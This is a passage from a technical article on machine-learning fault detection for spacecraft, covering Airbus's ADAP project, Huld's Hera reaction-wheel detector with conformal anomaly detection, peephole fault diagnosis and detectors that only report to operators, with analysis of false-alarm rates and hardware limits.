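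Several low-level monitors in the classical layer checked the sensor's power, temperature, current, status bits and pointing signal. If any of these checks had failed, the satellite would have switched to another sensor. But the sensor was not broken, so the monitors could not identify it as the source of the problem. The apparent attitude error grew until a higher-level monitor put the satellite into safe mode. Switching sensors would probably not have helped, because a spare of the same design would have looked at the same cold air.

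The learned detector, an autoencoder, received 60 samples at a time from 13 channels. Airbus reports that the detector related the sensor's output to the satellite's position in orbit and flagged the sensor several time steps before the classical layer reacted. Operators who had investigated the original failure confirmed that the flagged peaks were abnormal. The detector therefore traced the problem to one unit, while the classical layer found only a general loss of pointing.

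To avoid safe mode, the satellite would also need a suitable response, such as ignoring the sensor over the affected latitudes. Airbus notes that the classical layer could have avoided safe mode only with a complex software patch written for this failure. Ales had planned to replace such patches with ADAP's second module, prognosis, which learns the signature of a known failure from past telemetry so that the spacecraft can apply a recovery designed for that failure. The team tried this module only on the attitude sensor case, because the other two failures were one-off events.

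### An antenna lost within its limits

The payload antenna warms and cools a great deal on every orbit as the sunlight on it changes. The classical layer would have switched the antenna off if a reading crossed an upper or lower temperature limit. The engineers had set these limits far apart to avoid false alarms.

A design error that nobody had found on the ground then caused temperatures to rise steeply in an unusual combination of places, though every reading stayed within its limits. The heating led to a corona discharge, an electrical breakdown of the gas around a component, which permanently damaged the antenna. Operators on the ground observed the anomaly four hours after it began, too late to save the antenna.

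Airbus writes that no classical design could have identified the fault without monitoring the temperature gradient, which the engineers had not planned to do. A PUS delta check might therefore have caught the steep rise if engineers had defined one. The case supports the argument that learned detectors can detect faults that engineers did not foresee, but it does not show that this fault was impossible to detect with rules.

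For the antenna, the team used a recurrent network as a forecasting detector, with 49 temperature channels and a window of 100 samples. On most channels, it raised an alarm some time steps before the point operators had marked as the start of the anomaly. Experts looked at the data again and agreed that the anomaly could have begun earlier.

Airbus concludes that ADAP could have prevented the discharge. To do so, ADAP would have needed authority to switch the antenna off, since a report to the ground would have waited for the same late contact. The alarm would also have had to come early enough to prevent the damage, but Airbus gives the lead in time steps without stating how long a step is. Koch and colleagues write that the anomalies showed signs months before values went out of limits. This is hard to reconcile with a lead of a few time steps, or with an antenna whose temperatures never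 went out of limits.

### Two losses of solar power

A micrometeoroid hit can permanently disable part of a satellite's solar array. None of the four satellites had taken such a hit, so Airbus altered real telemetry to simulate one.

The classical layer usually monitors the battery's depth of discharge or the voltage of the main power line rather than the array's current, which varies with eclipses, the seasons, the satellite's orientation and the ageing of the panels. These measurements are more reliable, but they change only after the satellite has been drawing on its battery for some time. The satellite then disconnects non-essential equipment and, on most missions, enters safe mode. If a damaged array still produces enough power for normal work, these monitors may not react.

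The learned detector, a larger autoencoder with 6 input channels, flagged the simulated damage as soon as the current dropped. Its accuracy of 0.999 was the best result in the project but the least realistic, because the team had inserted the fault and knew exactly which samples were faulty, and real damage might be less distinct.

A failure on one of the sister satellites was a better test. An operator had set the onboard clock incorrectly, so the satellite miscalculated its position and turned its solar panels away from the Sun, and the current fell to zero. The classical layer reacted only when the battery voltage dropped below its limit, and the satellite went into safe mode. Airbus had trained the detector on a different satellite, but when it ran the telemetry from this failure through the detector, the loss of current was flagged immediately.

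This is the project's best evidence that a learned detector can find a real failure its designers had not prepared for, on a satellite it had not trained on. However, a drop to zero current is about the easiest to detect, and the alarm would have pointed to the solar array when the fault was in the clock. Switching to spare power equipment would have left the panels facing the wrong way. An early warning would still have been useful, because operators or a more general recovery could have turned the satellite back to the Sun before the battery ran down.

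### The scores and the false alarms behind them

Koch and colleagues published the results below. Specificity is the share of normal samples that raise no alarm, so a specificity of 0.9 means 10% of normal samples raise a false alarm.

| Failure | Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude sensor | Prognosis | 0.483 | 0.392 | 0.063 | 0.902 |
| Attitude sensor | Detection, original | 0.825 | 0.881 | 0.752 | 0.899 |
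| Attitude sensor | Detection, quantized | 0.589 | 0.568 | 0.736 | 0.442 |
| Attitude sensor | Detection, quantized with retraining | 0.661 | 0.664 | 0.647 | 0.674 |
| Antenna | Detection, original | 0.923 | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.927 |
| Antenna | Detection, on ADAP hardware | 0.810 | 0.725 | 0.933 | 0.708 |
| Solar array | Detection, original | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Solar array | Detection, quantized | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

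The figures imply that about half of the test samples for the attitude sensor were faulty, and about 45% of those for the antenna. In orbit, faults would be far rarer and precision much lower. If f is the share of samples that are faulty, R the recall and S the specificity, then:

precision = f · R / (f · R + (1 − f) · (1 − S))

With half of the samples faulty, this gives a precision of 0.88 for the original attitude-sensor detector, as in the table. If only 1% were faulty, the same detector's precision would fall to about 0.07, so about 93 out of 100 flagged samples would be false alarms.

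Some of these false alarms may have been early detections. The scores depend on where the operators marked the start of each anomaly, so a detector that correctly reacts earlier scores lower. Airbus considers the attitude-sensor detector very good in practice despite its modest scores, and Ales concludes that FDIR needs its own metrics. The Astrone KI team later used one such metric, reaction precision. The ADAP team did not publish scores with corrected labels, so it is unclear how many of the alarms were early detections.

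The project's accounts also disagree. Ales gives an accuracy of more than 90% for the attitude sensor, whereas the table gives 0.825. The disagreement over the prognosis module is much larger. Ales says it can recognise the anomaly's signature, and Airbus reports that all three types of classifier it tried worked very well. One of them was a recurrent network with 22,081 parameters. Koch and colleagues tested a network of the same type and size, and it flagged a smaller share of faulty samples (6.3%) than of normal ones (9.8%).

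Koch and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the network had learned details of its training data that did not carry over to new data. It had scored much better on the validation data, which developers use to check a model while building it. The favourable accounts may rely on those earlier scores. If so, the test result better indicates how the module would perform in orbit, and it does not justify letting the module start a recovery.

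### What happened on the way to the hardware

The team quantized the attitude-sensor and solar-array models to fit them onto the accelerator, storing their numbers as low-precision integers. This introduces small rounding errors at every step of the calculation.

For the attitude sensor, quantization lowered accuracy from 0.825 to 0.589 and specificity from 0.899 to 0.442. The quantized model flagged 74% of faulty samples but also 56% of normal ones, up from 10% before quantization, so an alarm from it is weak evidence of a fault.

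Persistency would help less than one might expect. If errors in successive samples were independent, a persistency of three would still raise false alarms on 0.1% of normal triples with the original model and 17% with the quantized one. The true rates are probably higher, because the windows overlap, as they do in Astrone KI, and so successive errors are likely to be correlated. Such a detector would repeatedly switch off a healthy sensor if it could start a recovery by itself.

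The team then used quantization-aware training, which applies the rounding while the model trains. Specificity rose to 0.674, but recall fell to 0.647. Koch and colleagues write that this method can recover the lost accuracy, although in their table it recovers only about 30% of the loss. Airbus calls the result on the hardware poor.

Resetting the alarm threshold might not have solved the problem, because rounding seems to have made normal and faulty data harder to tell apart. If rounding had only made every reconstruction error larger, the quantized model would also have caught more of the faulty samples, but it caught slightly fewer.

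The accounts contradict each other on the solar array model. Koch and colleagues report that it kept all of its accuracy after quantization and needed no retraining. According to Airbus, quantization cut its performance by about 50%, and retraining restored it to roughly the original level. Both describe a model with 62,145 parameters. They agree that the final version worked well, but anyone planning a similar detector would want to know whether quantization is harmless or halves performance until the model is retrained.

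Losses this large are unusual. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025), a survey of neural networks on programmable chips, found that slight losses are common but the networks still work. *FPGA-Enabled Machine Learning Applications in Earth Observation* (2025) puts the typical loss at under 1%, but cites an image classifier that lost more than 50%. The Astrone KI network kept its scores on both of its boards. Quantization is therefore not a general obstacle, but a detector's score on a desktop computer is not enough to approve it for flight.

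Engineers can also redesign a network to be smaller. In *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026) redesigned a forecasting detector for ESA telemetry, reducing its memory use from 2,043 to 59 kilobytes. Precision stayed above 99%, but the share of anomalies detected fell from 72.3% to 61.6%. With a classical layer underneath, this loss is more acceptable than ADAP's. Goetze and colleagues explain that operators generally mind false alarms more than missed anomalies, because they can rely on the spacecraft's existing autonomy for basic protection.

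The team ran the antenna detector on a second accelerator, generated with a tool from the software company MathWorks. The model kept its accuracy on the vendor's standard setup, but inside the complete ADAP system, false alarms rose from 7% to 29% of normal samples. The team suspected that another part of the chip was interfering with the accelerator's memory but did not confirm it. MathWorks' *Airbus Designs Onboard FPGA-Based Deep Learning Processor Using MATLAB* reports that the processor worked reliably and does not mention the increase in false alarms.

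A fault like this would be difficult to notice in orbit. The model delivers its results on time and in the right format, so watchdogs and heartbeat checks pass. The classical layer monitors the spacecraft's temperatures and voltages and cannot check whether the detector's output is correct. One remedy would be to periodically feed the detector stored telemetry and compare its output with the known correct answer. The published ADAP design does not include such a test.

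### From one satellite to its sisters

Airbus wanted a detector that engineers could train on one satellite and use on the others. Ales had set the goal of deploying the detector across a constellation without tailoring it to each satellite.

This failed for the attitude sensor, where performance dropped by more than 50% on another satellite, even though the platforms were identical and all four satellites had suffered the same disturbance. Airbus suspects inconsistent labels and differences in scale between the satellites' channels, since the team had reused the scaling from the first satellite. It considers overfitting less likely but cannot rule it out. If scaling is the main cause, engineers could recalculate it from normal data on each new satellite, but they would first have to collect that data in orbit, so the detector would not be ready at launch.

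The antenna detector raised no false alarms on the other satellites. Those satellites had never had a thermal anomaly, so the test could not show whether the detector would find one. Ales nevertheless lists detecting failures on another satellite among the thermal results. That claim conflicts with the summary report and would fit only the power system, where the detector found the loss caused by the wrong clock setting.

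Transfer between satellites also gave mixed results in later work on a different task. *Temporal and Multimodal Deep Learning for Cyberattack Detection in LEO Satellite Systems* (2026) trained detectors on one satellite and tested them on another. The best model scored 90% on a combined measure of precision and recall, and the worst scored 15%. Results also depended on which satellite supplied the training data. Brighenti and Caudepon (2024), in *AI-Based On-Board Reconfigurable FDIR and Lifetime Prediction for Constellations*, are more optimistic and expect one configuration to serve every satellite in a constellation that has the same components and works in similar conditions. However, they tested their system only on simulated data, and ADAP's attitude-sensor detector did not transfer even though its satellites had the same components and worked in similar conditions.

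### A supplement or a replacement

People who work on learned fault detection disagree about what it is for. ESA said it wanted ADAP to be a generic, reusable solution that would make FDIR faster and cheaper to develop. Ales lists complex, expensive FDIR design and costly spare hardware among the problems to solve, and expects savings in design, implementation and testing. An earlier Airbus presentation, *AOCS/GNC Autonomy and FDIR* (Bergner, Falcoz and colleagues, 2019), went further and described a learned method intended "to replace L2 algorithms", the classical monitoring at the level of units and subsystems.

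By contrast, Brighenti and Caudepon describe their system as an independent agent that complements the classical FDIR. Gallon and colleagues also keep the traditional system as a fallback for cases where the AI could fail.

These aims conflict. To design a classical layer, engineers have to identify every failure they want to guard against, make it visible in the telemetry, attach monitors and set the limits. They still have to do all of this if the classical layer is to remain a complete fallback, and the learned detector adds more work. By Ales's account, the ADAP team had to prepare data repeatedly and deal with incompatible software and poorly documented accelerators.

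A learned detector could still save money in operations. Airbus points out that unforeseen anomalies are often expensive to resolve in orbit, and each avoided safe mode means less lost service. An antenna is worth far more than the few watts a coprocessor uses. This argument holds even if the detector does not simplify the classical layer, but it depends on the detector raising few false alarms, because operators have to investigate those too.

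The proposal by Bergner and colleagues falls in between. The learned detector would take over at unit and subsystem level, while classical monitors would remain at the higher levels and could still trigger safe mode. Engineers would save much of the work of tuning individual checks, but any fault the detector missed would go straight to the higher levels, where recovery is more disruptive. The classical layer would still protect the spacecraft from loss, but the spacecraft's availability would depend on the learned detector. Operators could also no longer switch the detector off without leaving a gap in monitoring. Bergner and colleagues acknowledge that a learned system might need more testing, which could offset some of the saved effort.

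There is not yet a strong case for replacing classical monitoring with ADAP. On its intended hardware, the attitude-sensor detector flagged a third of normal samples even after retraining. Airbus also made compatibility with PUS-based FDIR one of the design's two main requirements, so ADAP as built adds to the classical layer. The team did not publish an estimate of the engineering time ADAP would save.

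Savings may be hardest to achieve in constellations, where Airbus expects the largest benefit. Engineers design the classical layer once and reuse its rules, with few changes, on every satellite of the same type. If each satellite needs its own training data, labels and tests, the cost of the learned detector grows with the size of the fleet.

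## Two reaction-wheel detectors, and how far their alarms can be trusted

The Astrone KI network outputs 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise, so the spacecraft cannot distinguish a confident alarm from a doubtful one. Two European teams have tried to add more information to alarms about reaction wheels, the spinning masses that turn a satellite. The technology company Huld built a detector for ESA's asteroid probe Hera that also estimates how reliable each result is. Researchers from the University of Bologna, Thales Alenia Space and ESA extracted a description of the fault from inside their own network.

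### How a reaction wheel wears out

A reaction wheel is a flywheel driven by an electric motor. When the motor speeds the wheel up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other, because their total angular momentum stays the same. A satellite needs at least three wheels to turn about all three axes, and many carry a fourth as a reserve.

Reaction wheels spin almost all the time, so they fail more often than most other parts. Wheel failures compromised the Kepler and Dawn missions and the Solar Dynamics Observatory. *Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels* (Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and colleagues, 2025) explains that these failures tend to start in the bearings, where the lubricant can change or the area of contact can grow. Friction usually changes before the wheel fails, which gives operators time to act. The operators of ESA's XMM-Newton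 telescope, for example, re-lubricated its wheels in flight.

The sensors do not measure friction, but the computer can estimate it from the wheel's speed and the motor current:

friction torque = J · (rate of change of speed) − K · (motor current)

J is the wheel's inertia and K is a constant of the motor. At constant speed the first term is zero, so the motor only has to overcome friction. Suppose a wheel draws 0.2 amperes at constant speed and up to 1 ampere while speeding up. If its friction doubles, it will draw 0.4 amperes at constant speed, which is far below any limit that allows normal acceleration. Limit checks are weakest at catching faults like this one, which show only in the relation between current and speed.

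Friction also jumps in healthy wheels, for example when oil collects in small pockets, so a detector that reacted to every jump would raise constant false alarms.

### A detector trained before its spacecraft flew

Hera left Earth in October 2024 for the asteroid Dimorphos and was due to arrive in November 2026, according to ESA's *10 asteroid mysteries that Hera will explore*. During the cruise, controllers typically contacted it twice a week, so a wheel fault could develop for days before anyone noticed. ESA's *Cruise control* (2026) adds that Hera launched without its full classical FDIR, and the team had to watch it carefully until the missing functions were on board. Huld's detector could not have replaced those functions, because it detects faults but has no recoveries of its own.

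Huld began work before there was any Hera telemetry. ESA supplied data from two older spacecraft, Mars Express and XMM-Newton, but Harwot (2023) notes in *AI FDIR* that such data usually contain no failures. Huld decided to build a separate small model for each subsystem. One large model for the whole spacecraft performed no better, although in theory it could find unforeseen links between subsystems. The team also considered including telecommands in the input to indicate what the spacecraft was about to do, but this would have required complex development, precise time synchronisation and a detailed understanding of the spacecraft.

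The best early version worked in two stages. An encoder turned each window of telemetry into a short list of numbers, and a nearest-neighbour search measured how far that list was from 10,000 stored examples. The encoder was a Siamese network, which consists of two copies with identical weights. It trains on pairs of windows, one genuine and one false, and learns to place them far apart. Voldřich (2024), in *Embedded AI-based FDIR system for HERA mission*, compared it with other models on data from the two older spacecraft:

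| Encoder | Basis of the anomaly score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese convolutional network | Distance to stored examples | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Variational convolutional autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | Distance to stored examples | 0.840 | 0.808 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.766 | 0.764 |

All the faults in this test were artificial. Unlike an autoencoder, the Siamese network also needs artificial faults for training. If the test faults resembled the training faults, a score of 0.995 is weak evidence that the network would recognise a real worn bearing.

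### Four months of Hera data

After launch, Huld moved to telemetry from Hera itself. *Hera AI FDIR* (Voldrich, Luschykov and colleagues, 2025) used data from the first four months of the flight, from October 2024 to February 2025, which contained no real anomalies. The spacecraft recorded the current, torque, speed and two temperatures of each of its four wheels every 16 seconds. The team left out the temperatures because outside influences affected them, they largely followed current and torque, and one was missing for the first month. The detector therefore has 12 channels, three for each wheel.

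The detector uses only every 40th measurement, or one every 640 seconds, and its window holds 36 of them, which covers about six hours. The team chose this length by experiment, and it suits a bearing whose friction rises over hours or days. A much slower change would barely show within one window, although the detector might still flag the combination of speed and current as unusual.

The detector is poorly suited to fast faults. A disturbance that lasts five minutes has only a 47% chance of coinciding with a sample. If the spacecraft ran the detector once per sample and required three consecutive abnormal results, it would react 21 to 32 minutes after the fault became detectable. A seized wheel or short-circuited motor needs a response within seconds, which has to come from the classical layer's limit checks on speed and current.

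The team also replaced the two-stage model. The Siamese network still performed best among the two-stage models on Hera data, but it depended on invented faults, and its two separate parts made its results hard to explain. The best single-stage model was a form of deep support vector data description, or deep SVDD. In this method, a network can train on normal data alone. It learns to place normal windows close to a central point, and a window's distance from that point is its anomaly score.

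The team tested the detector by adding a steady trend or random noise to one or two of the 12 channels. Faults in two channels were usually easier to detect, and noise in a single channel was the hardest case. The team warned that the high accuracy came partly from the large number of normal windows in the test. A trend imitates growing friction reasonably well, but a worn bearing would change current and speed together in a way that an arbitrary trend does not.

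### Teaching the detector that commands are normal

When the ground commands Hera to turn, the current and torque of its reaction wheels spike. These spikes are healthy but rare, so a model trained on mostly quiet telemetry tends to give them high anomaly scores. The detector has no telecommand channel to indicate that a turn is under way.

To deal with this, Voldrich and colleagues ran a first version of the model over all the normal data, picked out the windows with the highest scores, and included these more often when they retrained it. This resembles boosting, a family of machine-learning methods that concentrate on the examples a model gets wrong. Training on more commanded turns teaches the model to place them near the centre, so they should raise fewer false alarms.

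The method depends on the data being normal. If one wheel had already begun to degrade during those four months, its windows would probably be among the highest-scoring, and the retraining would teach the model to accept them. Engineers could reduce this risk by checking each high-scoring window against the command log before using it for retraining. Even with clean data, a model that tolerates spikes may miss a fault that looks like a commanded turn.

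The retraining also covers only the commands in the data. ESA's controllers kept activity low during the cruise, but when Hera is near the asteroid, it has to keep its instruments pointed at a moving target. The wheels may then behave in healthy ways that are absent from the detector's training data.

### Turning a score into a false-alarm rate

A distance from a central point is hard to interpret, so engineers have to guess where to set the alarm threshold. Huld therefore added conformal anomaly detection, a method Laxhammar and Falkman described in 2015. It converts any anomaly score into a p-value, which shows how unusual the score is compared with scores from healthy data.

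Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, set out the procedure. Engineers first put aside n healthy windows that the model did not train on, called the calibration set, and record their scores. For each new window, the computer counts how many calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. If that number is k, then:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

If a calibration set has 999 windows and only four score at least as high as a new window from Hera's wheels, the new window's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. With an alarm threshold α of 0.01, the computer raises an alarm.

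The threshold has a direct interpretation. For a healthy window:

probability that p ≤ α is at most α

This follows from counting ranks. Suppose the new window is healthy and comes from the same conditions as the calibration windows, so that every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely (statisticians call such data exchangeable). The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. An alarm requires one of the top ten ranks, so its probability is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

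The bound holds however good the model is, but it does not limit missed faults. A useless model would still raise false alarms on at most 1% of healthy windows, but it would miss nearly every fault.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high. At one window every 640 seconds, Hera's detector would produce 135 results a day, and an α of 0.01 would allow more than one false alarm a day on average. To allow only one a year, engineers would need an α of about 1 in 49,000. Because p cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), they would also need about 49,000 calibration windows, as many as the detector processes in a year.

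Huld had far less data than that. Four months contain only about 450 non-overlapping six-hour windows. Even if the team had used all of them for calibration and set the alarm at the smallest possible p-value, a healthy spacecraft would raise a false alarm every three or four days on average. Voldrich and colleagues report 100,000 samples for training and 20,000 each for validation and testing. If each sample is a window, most share measurements with many others, so together they contain much less information than 140,000 independent windows would.

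The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets engineers might have collected, whereas a spacecraft would use one set for months. With 999 independent windows and an α of 0.01, the actual false-alarm rate for one set typically lies between about 0.7% and 1.3%. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe corrections that make the guarantee hold, with high probability, for the set in use, but with these corrections the detector misses more faults.

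### Why the bound weakens for telemetry

Successive windows of telemetry are not exchangeable. If the detector moves forward one sample at a time, neighbouring windows share 35 of their 36 samples, so false alarms tend to come in runs, as in Astrone KI. Wheels also age, and the mission changes. If the calibration windows come from a quiet cruise, nearly all healthy windows from a busier period may rank near the top.

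Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026) give a bound for this case in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, using a result that Barber and colleagues published in 2023. If all calibration scores count equally, it is:

probability of a false alarm ≤ α + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1)

Each d measures how much the statistical behaviour of the whole sequence would change if the new score swapped places with one calibration score. It is 0 if the swap makes no difference and 1 if the original and swapped sequences are completely distinguishable. If the values of d average 0.05, an α of 0.01 guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most about 6%. For Hera's detector, the upper limit on false alarms would rise from about one a day to about eight. The true number could be much lower, but engineers cannot measure d directly from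 a single flight, so they no longer have a firm limit on false alarms.

One remedy is to give more weight to the calibration windows that most resemble present conditions. A simple version favours recent data, and Martinez Gil and colleagues developed a method that learns the weights as new data arrive. Both could be risky for a wheel, because if the weights follow recent data while a bearing slowly deteriorates, the detector may come to treat the deterioration as normal. Down-weighting old windows also reduces the effective size of the calibration set, which raises the smallest possible p-value.

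Conformal martingales, which Hennhöfer and colleagues describe, suit slow faults better because they accumulate evidence over many p-values. In one version, the evidence starts at 1 and the computer multiplies it by 0.5/√p after each window. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the evidence unchanged, larger values shrink it, and a value of 0.01 multiplies it by five, so three such values in a row would raise it from 1 to 125. If the assumptions hold, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 100 for a healthy wheel is at most 1%, however long the mission lasts.

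Each p-value must be valid given all the earlier ones, which is a demanding assumption. With overlapping windows, one odd reading could produce all three small values. Separate windows would avoid this, and three of them would take about 19 hours, which is acceptable for a bearing that wears out over weeks. Huld's published results do not include this method.

### Two rules for raising an alarm

Huld's software outputs the detector's verdict, the result of the conformal test and a confidence value. The confidence value estimates how likely the verdict is to stay the same if the data vary slightly. The team considered common alternatives, such as running several models and comparing their answers, but found them too demanding for the processor.

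Voldrich and colleagues tested two rules for combining the outputs of the detector and the conformal test. The "reckless" rule raises an alarm only if both indicate an anomaly. The "cautious" rule raises one if either does, or if confidence is low. The test included seven artificial faults, among them drift, spikes, signal dropout and a broken correlation between channels. The cautious rule missed fewer faults but raised more false alarms.

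If the detector raises a false alarm on 2% of healthy windows and the conformal test on 1%, the combined rate under the cautious rule is between 2% and 3%, plus any alarms from low confidence. Under the reckless rule, the rate would be 0.02% if the two sets of false alarms were independent, but it could reach 1% if every false alarm from the conformal test coincided with one from the detector.

A rate near 1% is more realistic, because both outputs depend on the same model and data. If both only apply a threshold to the same score, the reckless rule is equivalent to the stricter threshold and the cautious rule to the looser one, so agreement between the outputs would add no evidence. The confidence value may add some, since it tests the model in a different way.

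Huld named the rules "cautious" and "reckless" based on the danger of missing a fault. For a detector that can switch off a wheel by itself, the reckless rule is safer because it starts fewer unnecessary recoveries. The cautious rule suits a detector that only reports to the ground, so a mission could use it for reports and the reckless rule for recovery.

PUS functional monitors could combine the outputs under either rule. Reporting low confidence as a separate event would also be sensible, because an operator who reads "anomaly" will look for a fault in the wheel when the real problem may be that the model received data unlike its training data.

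### Fitting the detector onto Hera's computer

Hera's computer has a LEON3, a radiation-tolerant processor with two cores. Huld designed the detector to run on one core without an operating system, a graphics chip or an accelerator like ADAP's. In 2023, one inference took 75 milliseconds, of which the encoder used 32 and the nearest-neighbour search 44. At one inference every 640 seconds, the detector uses about 0.01% of the core's time.

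Memory was the tighter constraint. The program needed about 20 kilobytes of working memory and 750 kilobytes of permanent storage, more than half of which held the 10,000 stored examples. Deep SVDD does not need these examples, because it compares each window with a single centre. By 2025, the model's calculations needed a working area of 15.78 kilobytes, and inference was faster than with the Siamese network. Quantization, which ruined one of ADAP's detectors, would have saved only about 11 kilobytes here, with no gain in speed.

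Most of the difficulty was in the software. Huld used TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, a version of Google's machine-learning software for very small computers. It stores the bytes of each number in the opposite order from LEON3, so Huld wrote a patch that lets engineers swap the bytes on the ground before they load the model. The patch also keeps memory allocation fixed, a common rule for safe flight software. Voldřich, Málek and colleagues (2025) describe the aim of this work as a "nearly production-ready system" in the abstract of their *Hera AI FDIR* talk.

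In October 2025, the team still listed running the detector on Hera's second core as a future improvement. No published account reports that it has run there since. ESA's *Deep space software upgrade for Hera’s asteroid visit*, which covers the main software update of July 2026, does not mention a learned detector.

A test may now be possible. In *Your chance to run software in deep space on ESA's asteroid mission*, ESA (2026) invited European companies and researchers to propose experiments for the second core. ESA planned to choose the winners in mid-October 2026 and run their software during August 2027, after Hera's main mission. The first core will keep flying the spacecraft while the guest software runs in a protected area. If the guest software causes problems, ESA will shut it off at once, which would leave the classical layer running alone.

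Huld's detector would need some adaptation because ESA will let guest software run for only two or three hours at a time. In three hours the detector would collect at most 17 of the 36 samples in its window, so it could not produce any results unless it also received stored telemetry from the hours before. The same problem would occur after a reboot in normal service, when the detector would produce no results for about six hours.

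### Reading the fault from inside the network

A p-value can show that a window is unusual, but not which wheel is faulty. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026) address this in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*. They trained an autoencoder on telemetry from an ESA Earth observation mission with four reaction wheels. Each wheel provides four signals, and each window contains 16 samples of all 16 channels. The network has about two million parameters, and its reconstruction error is the anomaly score. When the score passes a threshold, a second program examines the network's middle layer, where the window is most compressed.

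It produces what the team calls a peephole, a short list of labels with a probability for each:

1. The program reduces the signals entering that layer to 50 numbers. It does so with singular value decomposition, a standard method that keeps the directions to which the layer responds most strongly.
2. It compares these numbers with 50 clusters found in earlier data and calculates the probability that the window belongs to each cluster.
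3. It looks up how often each label occurred in each cluster and averages these shares, using the probabilities from the previous step as weights.

Suppose 90% of the labelled windows in cluster A contained an offset and 10% a step, while in cluster B the shares were 20% and 80%. If a new window has a 0.7 probability of belonging to A and a 0.3 probability of belonging to B, its peephole for "offset" is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69, and for "step" it is 0.31. None of this requires another neural network, so engineers can inspect the clusters and the table of shares.

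The team created labelled examples by adding five artificial faults to healthy telemetry: random noise, a constant offset, a single spike, a step and a distortion of the signal's frequency content. In one version, the fault affected all 16 channels, and in the other it affected only the four channels of one wheel.

The autoencoder detected these faults almost perfectly. Its AUC, the probability that a faulty window scores higher than a normal one, was 1 for every type of fault in all channels and fell to 0.97 for one type when only one wheel was affected. The team set the threshold to keep false alarms below 1 in 1,000 normal windows, or about one a week at Hera's 135 windows a day. However, the artificial faults were on average as strong as the telemetry signal, and the first signs of bearing wear would probably be much weaker.

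The peepholes were less reliable than the alarms. With faults in all channels, they usually identified the fault type correctly but sometimes confused the frequency distortion with noise and steps. With a fault in one wheel, they also tended to confuse offsets with steps, which is fairly harmless because both mean that a signal has shifted to a new level.

Errors about the location matter more. The peepholes identified the right wheel for spikes and noise, but for the other three types they strongly favoured the first wheel, RW0, even when the fault was elsewhere. Capelli and colleagues attribute this bias to the autoencoder and count its discovery as a benefit of the method, since the bias did not show in the near-perfect AUC. They do not establish why the network favours RW0, or compare peepholes with the simpler approach of checking which wheel's signals the autoencoder reconstructs worst.

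The bias affects faults that resemble wear, because higher friction at constant speed appears as an offset in the motor current. If a satellite automatically switched off the wheel that the peephole detector flagged, it might shut down a healthy RW0 and keep the worn wheel running. That would leave three wheels, the minimum for full control, with one of them close to failure.

The test data also contained one real anomaly that experts had identified. The peepholes indicated an offset or a step, which agreed with the telemetry. This is encouraging, but one case is not enough to estimate how often the labels would be right.

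### From a label to an action

For now, peepholes are most useful to operators. When an alarm comes with a probable fault type and location, operators know which signals to examine first and can check the diagnosis against the telemetry before acting. If the same wheel keeps appearing in the labels, they also have reason to suspect the detector.

The classical layer could check the labels before acting on them. Each combination of wheel and fault type could raise its own event, which Service 19 could link to a test of the named wheel. For a suspected rise in friction, the procedure could briefly switch off the motor and measure how quickly the wheel slows down, while the other three hold the satellite steady. With no motor current, friction is the only thing slowing the wheel, so the result would not depend on the neural network. If the wheel passed, the procedure could test the others before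 changing anything. Capelli and colleagues have not tested such a recovery or reported how the software runs on a flight processor. Their autoencoder is also much larger than Huld's encoder, which took up 62 kilobytes.

Thales Alenia Space has also supported a method that needs no deep network. In AI4Europe's *ULTIMATE*, a description of a European research project, the company's stated aim is to add preventive monitoring to the classical onboard FDIR. In the same project, Penacho Riveiros and colleagues developed an algorithm that estimates friction from the wheel's speed and current and separates it into physical parts, including dry friction, which is the same at all speeds, and viscous friction from the lubricant, which grows with speed. The algorithm also finds the sudden jumps and attributes them to different processes in the bearing. Small trained classifiers then decide which of four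 anomalies is present.

On data from a Thales Alenia Space simulator, the algorithm detected anomalies with an accuracy of about 95% and a false-positive rate below 3%. Each window covered a few hours and contained about 80,000 measurements, compared with 36 for Huld's detector. The algorithm found an average of 26 jumps per window, and Huld's detector samples too rarely to follow such changes. The algorithm took about a tenth of a second on a laptop, but its speed on a processor such as LEON3 is still unknown.

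For dry and viscous friction, the trained classifier amounts to a threshold on a single number. An onboard computer could calculate that number and pass it to an ordinary PUS parameter monitor as if it were another sensor reading. The classical layer would then check friction directly against a limit, and engineers could inspect both the limit and the formula used to calculate the number. The check would still cover only the forms of wear that the physical model includes.

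## OPS-SAT and the Columbus module: detectors that report but do not act

The most cautious way to add a learned detector to a working spacecraft is to give it live data and let it only send messages for people to read. Only the classical layer can start a recovery. Two European projects tried similar arrangements. In an experiment called SESAM, the French space agency, CNES, adapted its ground monitoring software to run on ESA's OPS-SAT satellite. Airbus built a demonstrator called ORBIT-STAR for Columbus, the European laboratory on the International Space Station.

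### A boundary around normal behaviour

SESAM grew out of NOSTRADAMUS, which CNES control centres have used since 2016. Before then, CNES ran limit checks on each new batch of telemetry and reviewed daily minimums, means and maximums once a month, according to *Improving Spacecraft Health Monitoring with Automatic Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Fuertes, Picart and colleagues, 2016). The limit checks missed unusual behaviour that stayed within the limits, and the monthly review came too late for a quick response.

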